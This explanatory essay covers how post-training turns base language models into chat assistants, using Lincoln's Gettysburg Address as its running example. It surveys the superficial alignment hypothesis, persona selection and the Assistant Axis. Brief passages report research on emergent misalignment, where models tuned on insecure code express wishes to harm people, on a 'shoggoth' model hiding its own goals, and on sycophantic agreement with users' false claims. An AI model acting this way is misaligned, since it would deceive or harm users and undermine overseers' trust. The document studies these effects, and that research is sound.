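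P(recitation) = P(the reply starts with the text) × P(the rest follows correctly, given that start)

The table applies this to the Gettysburg Address with invented numbers. The 78% is the figure given earlier for 250 tokens, each with a probability of 0.999.

| Model and prompt | Reply starts with the text | Rest follows correctly | Full recitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, first line as plain text | 95% | 78% | 74% |
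| Chat model, first line pasted | 2% | 78% | 1.6% |
| Chat model, asked for the speech | 97% | 78% | 76% |

Someone who tested the chat model only by pasting the first line could wrongly conclude that it had forgotten the speech.

Chat models do recite public-domain texts. In Benzon's sessions, ChatGPT wrote out Hamlet's soliloquy and more than half of the Gettysburg Address. The request "Recite the Gettysburg Address." gives only the speech's title, so the words must come from the model's parameters unless the application looks them up on the web. A test of memory has to rule out web lookup.

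Chat models can also still continue unfamiliar text, since those tested in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* continued ordinary passages on request. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) found that the base version of Llama 3.1 405B reproduces text from copyrighted books far more readily than the chat version, although the chat version still has much of it in memory.

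Post-training is unlikely to make a model forget a famous speech. The tuning data is tiny compared with the pre-training data, and it probably contains few wrong versions of the speech to compete with the memorised words. In the Hubble experiments, small models did forget passages they had seen only early in pre-training, but this took far more additional training than instruction tuning provides.

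### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, proposed a more general version of this idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis. "Alignment" here means the training that turns a base model into an assistant. The hypothesis has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pre-training.
2. Post-training teaches it which style and format to use with users.
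3. A small set of examples is therefore enough.

If this is right, a chat model learns Lincoln's speech and its history in pre-training, and tuning only makes it present that knowledge as an explanation. A few examples of helpful answers should be enough to cause this change, even if none mentions Lincoln.

To test the hypothesis, Zhou and colleagues built a model called LIMA by tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 examples, without preference training. They took 750 examples from the question site Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, and wrote another 200 themselves in the style of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers compared LIMA's replies with those of other chat models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's reply equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with text-davinci-003. LIMA also did better than a model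 of the same size tuned on the 52,000 Alpaca examples.

These results were good evidence that 1,000 examples could produce a usable assistant, although GPT-4 still won 57% of its comparisons and the results are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers read 50 of the replies and rated half of them excellent, while six failed to do what the prompt asked. The choice of examples also mattered. When they tuned a smaller model on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers, filtering the answers for quality raised its average rating by half a point on a six-point scale.

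This was indirect evidence, because good replies don't show what tuning changed in the model. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared base and chat models token by token in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had the chat version of Llama 2 7B answer 1,000 questions with greedy decoding. At each position in a reply, they gave the base version the question and the reply so far, and recorded how highly it ranked the token the chat version had chosen. That token was the base model's first choice in 77.7% of positions and among its top three in 92.2%.

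Most of the tokens that the base model ranked lower were stylistic words, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or parts of refusals, such as "sorry". The words that carried the facts usually ranked first. The base and chat models differed most at the start of a reply, and the base model could supply the facts once given an opening such as "Thank you for asking! The".

Counting the positions in a chat model's reply where the base model would choose the same token understates how much post-training changes behavior, because the base model sees the reply so far. Once a reply to Lincoln's line starts with "This is the opening of", a base model would also name the Gettysburg Address. If the two models differed only on the first token of a 40-token reply, they would agree at 97.5% of positions, even though the base model on its own might have recited the speech.

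Lin and colleagues also tested base models without tuning by putting a system prompt and three fixed examples of well-styled answers before each question. Prompted this way, the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B matched or beat their tuned chat versions on a set of 1,000 instructions. Like the results on dialogue prompts and on training with responses alone, this supports the view that base models can already answer questions.

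### Which parts of the hypothesis survive

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) objects that LIMA and its successors mainly tested chat, where a model needs mostly cosmetic changes to its style. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) summarises the 2024 paper as finding that style stopped improving after as few as 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving with more data. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning may be less superficial than chat style.

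These gains don't show whether post-training adds an ability or makes an existing one more reliable. *EvoLM* (2025) cites one study in which reinforcement learning amplified behaviors from pre-training, and another that casts doubt on whether it produces any new patterns of reasoning. Marks and colleagues also cite conflicting results. Models in one study struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pre-training data, but small models in another, tuned on difficult chess puzzles, seemed to learn to solve them from scratch.

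Whether tuning changes only a model's style or can also damage its knowledge depends partly on the tuning method. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, applied Lin and colleagues' comparison to two methods. LoRA trains a small set of added parameters, while full fine-tuning changes all or most of the model's own. With LoRA, the differences from the base model were concentrated in the first 5% of each sentence, and going from 1,000 to 326,000 examples hardly improved the replies. Full fine-tuning changed whole sentences and made the replies less accurate, often because the model borrowed wrong details from similar examples in the tuning data.

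In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), researchers isolated the superficial changes that alignment makes, added only those to a base model, and compared the result with the fully aligned model. The superficial changes accounted for much of the improvement, especially in safety and in avoiding toxic language, but not all of it.

Part of this disagreement comes from vague terms such as "knowledge" and "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a precise version. They define the complexity C of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. A program that can use a model's parameters, θ, may be much shorter, and the saving is the information that the model contains about the task:

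I(task; θ) = C(task) − C(task | θ)

Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many complex tasks become simple once a program can use a pre-trained model. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit. The researchers built such programs from compressed training examples, small sets of added parameters, or prompts. They tested mathematics, translation and instruction following with SmolLM3 3B and two Olmo 3 models. For some tasks, a 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong performance. A 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, more than 90,000 times as much.

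Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models before and after post-training. Pre-training made strong performance possible, but getting the best scores from a pre-trained model could take a program of megabytes or even gigabytes. After post-training, programs several orders of magnitude shorter reached the same scores. Post-training can matter a great deal even when the model already had the ability, because it makes the ability easy to use. The choice between explaining a speech and reciting it is an extreme case, because a single bit specifies the choice and changes the whole reply.

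The premise that knowledge comes from pre-training holds up well for facts and memorised texts such as the Gettysburg Address. It is probably too strong for abilities in general, given the chess result, and may become less accurate as developers spend more on post-training. The premise that post-training only selects a style is incomplete, since full fine-tuning can damage knowledge and some improvements are more than superficial. The conclusion that a little data is enough holds for making a model answer like an assistant, but not for getting its best reasoning. Explaining a pasted line mostly requires answering like an assistant, so it is among the behaviors the hypothesis explains best.

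### The Assistant as one character among many

Marks and colleagues propose that post-training selects a character rather than just a style. In their persona selection model, a base model learns to simulate many characters, because predicting a novel or a forum thread requires predicting what particular people would say. Post-training then refines one character, the Assistant, which is mainly what users interact with. Marks and colleagues credit the idea to earlier writers and say that their own contribution is to state it clearly and collect the evidence.

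If this account is right, training on an example should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply. This helps explain emergent misalignment, a surprising result in which models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests also expressed a desire to harm people. Someone who secretly puts vulnerabilities into code is more likely to be malicious, so the training made the Assistant more like a malicious character. When the user explicitly asked for insecure code in the training examples, the broader effect disappeared because writing it no longer suggested malice.

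A reference librarian given "Four score and seven years ago" would name the speech, while an actor in rehearsal might say the next line. Training on examples of helpful answers about recipes and programs would make the Assistant more like the librarian, so it would explain a quotation even if none of those examples included one.

A simpler explanation predicts the same behavior. The model may have learned only to respond to the user's message instead of finishing it. To separate the two explanations, researchers could tune one copy of a base model on an actor's answers to ordinary questions and another on a librarian's, with no quotations in either set. If the actor's copy finished famous lines more often, the character would matter as well as the pattern of responding.

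### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the Assistant inside three open chat models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, such as editor and ghost. Each model answered 240 questions under every prompt, or 1,200 per role, and another model judged how fully each reply fitted its role. For each role, the researchers took the replies that fitted well enough and averaged the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They treated each average as a point in a space with many dimensions and calculated the directions in which the roles differed most.

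The main direction was very similar in all three models. Roles such as bard, ghost and trickster were at one end, and reviewer, analyst and consultant were at the other. When the models answered without playing a role, their activations were only 0.03 from the consultant end, on a scale from 0 to 1 between the most extreme roles. In the next nine directions, they were at least 0.27 from either end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between these default activations and the average for all the fully played roles.

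The researchers then changed the activations along this axis while the models were writing. Steering away from the Assistant made the models more willing to take on other identities, and steering further often produced a mystical or theatrical style. Anthropic's summary of the study reports that models steered this way invented human names and life stories. Steering towards the Assistant made the models less likely to give harmful replies to role-play prompts meant to get around their training. The axis therefore has a causal effect on behavior.

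Roles near the Assistant's end include interpreter and tutor, who explain texts, while those at the other end include bard and actor, who perform them. This fits a chat model that explains Lincoln's opening instead of reciting the speech, though Lu and colleagues did not test pasted quotations.

"The Assistant Axis" tested whether the axis exists before post-training by running the chat version's replies through the base version of Gemma 2 27B. The main directions were nearly identical in the two versions, which shows that the base model already distinguishes the characters in a text in much the same way. But because it was reading the chat model's replies, this doesn't show that the base model would produce the Assistant by itself. Steering gave more direct evidence. Steering base models toward the Assistant's end of the axis made helpful human roles, such as consultants and coaches, more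 likely and spiritual roles less likely. The Assistant seems to build on helpful roles like these, which the models learned in pre-training.

Other traits also appear to form during pre-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for character traits, extracted early in pre-training, could still steer the finished chat model. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that researchers could detect emotional content in the activations of base models as accurately as in those of chat models.

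Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties a model only loosely to the Assistant persona. In simulated conversations, coding questions kept models close to that persona, but emotional disclosures and questions about their own nature moved them away from it. Anthropic adds that requests to write in a particular author's voice also moved them away. A request to deliver the Gettysburg Address as Lincoln might do the same.

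### Doubts about the persona account

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chat model's behavior the Assistant explains, and they describe a range of views. At one extreme, the operating system view, the model is a neutral engine that simulates characters, and any goals belong to the characters. At the other, the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the model has its own goals and only plays the Assistant. In the router view, which falls between these, post-training builds a simple mechanism that chooses between characters. For example, a model trained to keep users engaged could learn to switch to whichever character held a user's attention, even if no single character had that aim.

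The router and shoggoth views are rivals to the persona account because they allow post-training to build new dispositions. This is possible in principle, since networks that start from random parameters have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning alone. Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect less of this in chat models: post-training may teach a model relatively little that is new, and reusing an existing character is an easy way to produce the desired replies. They expect the first reason to weaken as post-training grows, but although post-training grew substantially during 2025, they had not found the persona account less useful that year.

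A study of the word "some" shows how hard it is to tell a new disposition from a selected character. In everyday speech, "some students passed" suggests that not all did, but in logic it is also true if all of them passed. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) reports that the base version of OLMo 3 chose the everyday reading in 75.6% of test items. After instruction tuning on written-out reasoning, it did so in 39.7%. In Tülu 3, the rate fell from 46.2% to 14.1% with DPO. In a Qwen model trained on another model's reasoning, it rose from 41.0% to 85.9%.

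Post-training evidently changed a default in these models, probably unintentionally. The persona account doesn't explain either outcome very well because it could fit both. One could say that post-training selected a character who thinks like a logician, or explain the Qwen result just as easily by saying that it selected a more conversational character. The account is most useful when it yields a prediction in advance, as with insecure code.

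### Comparing base and chat models directly

Researchers can also compare the two versions internally, for example by breaking their activations down into features, which are patterns that tend to respond to a recognisable concept. Marks and colleagues note that features found in a base model usually work in its chat version too. In one study they cite, under 1% of features were specific to the chat model. Such features often concern refusals, false information or the chat template. They add that features reused from pre-training may be easier to interpret, so current methods could miss some of the new ones.

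Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, compared attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They gave Llama 3.1 8B factual questions with a wrong answer stated as true, and measured how much each head contributed to the model's switch to that answer. Heads in earlier layers carried the stated answer forward, and heads in later layers retrieved the answer the model gave.

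| | Early heads, which carry the stated answer | Late heads, which retrieve an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by the base and chat versions' top ten | 7 | 9 |
| Average effect of the chat version's top ten, measured in the base version | 0.051 | 0.117 |
| Average effect of the same heads in the chat version | 0.116 | 0.118 |

In an experiment on factual questions in one small model, post-training left the retrieval of answers almost unchanged but more than doubled the effect of the attention heads that pass on what the user stated. We would expect this if a chat model kept its memory of a speech but gave more weight to the user's message. However, reciting a long text may use different heads.

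Statistical comparisons show a larger change. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) measured how well base and chat models predict about 80 million words of web pages, books, code and other ordinary text. It used perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

| Model | Perplexity per word, base version | Perplexity per word, post-trained version | Typical probability of the correct word |
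|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.856 | 13.911 | falls from 10.1% to 7.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 9.803 | 12.762 | falls from 10.2% to 7.8% |

Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters lowered the base models' perplexity by only about 1, so an increase of 3 or 4 is considerable. The chat models were still better at predicting conversational phrases and common expressions such as "have a word with", while the base version of Llama 2 was better at details such as source attributions and archival formatting.

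Post-training raised Llama 2's average loss per word on ordinary text by 0.34. If the loss on each of the 270 or so words of the Gettysburg Address rose by that much, sampling the exact speech would become about 10⁴⁰ times less likely, and the model would practically never recite it. In a chat model that does recite the speech, the increase must therefore fall mainly on other text. This is plausible because a model has many reasonable ways to continue an ordinary article but only one way to continue a memorised speech.

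### Whether a chat model still "just predicts text"

People who say a chat model just predicts text may be describing its mechanism or the aim of its training. The mechanism is the same as in a base model. Post-training changes the parameters that determine next-token probabilities but doesn't add a separate procedure for answering.

The training target does change, and with it the meaning of the probabilities:

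| Stage | What training favors | What the probabilities estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The token that came next in an existing text | How often texts continue that way |
| Instruction tuning | The next token of a chosen response | How often such responses continue that way |
| Preference training | A reply that judges or a reward model rate highly | No frequency in any collection of text |

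When a base model gives "our" a probability of 0.95 after Lincoln's first six words, one can check the estimate by counting documents. Counting can't check the 94.5% share of explanations in the worked example on preference training, because that figure came from balancing a high reward against staying close to the starting model.

One can still describe this as a kind of prediction, because the formula behind the 94.5% has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reward in place of the evidence. Marks and colleagues discuss a similar view, that a tuned model predicts text after updating its estimate of who is speaking, but they find it somewhat too strong for the evidence. The formula also describes an ideal result that real training may not reach.

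Chat models usually behave like base models outside the chat format. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without a chat template, it continued them as part of a programming notebook, including closing brackets and a version number, instead of writing a poem.

The Assistant's preferences do sometimes affect how the model predicts a user's words. In another test, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a harmless mathematics problem and a request to help poison a city's water. The model continued the message with the result that led to the mathematics problem 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of the time. Its base version typically gave the two results about equal chances in such tests, and a pure text predictor would not be expected to favor either one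 because of the Assistant's preferences. Those preferences have little bearing on Lincoln's speech, so a chat model given its first line as plain text will probably continue it much as a base model would.
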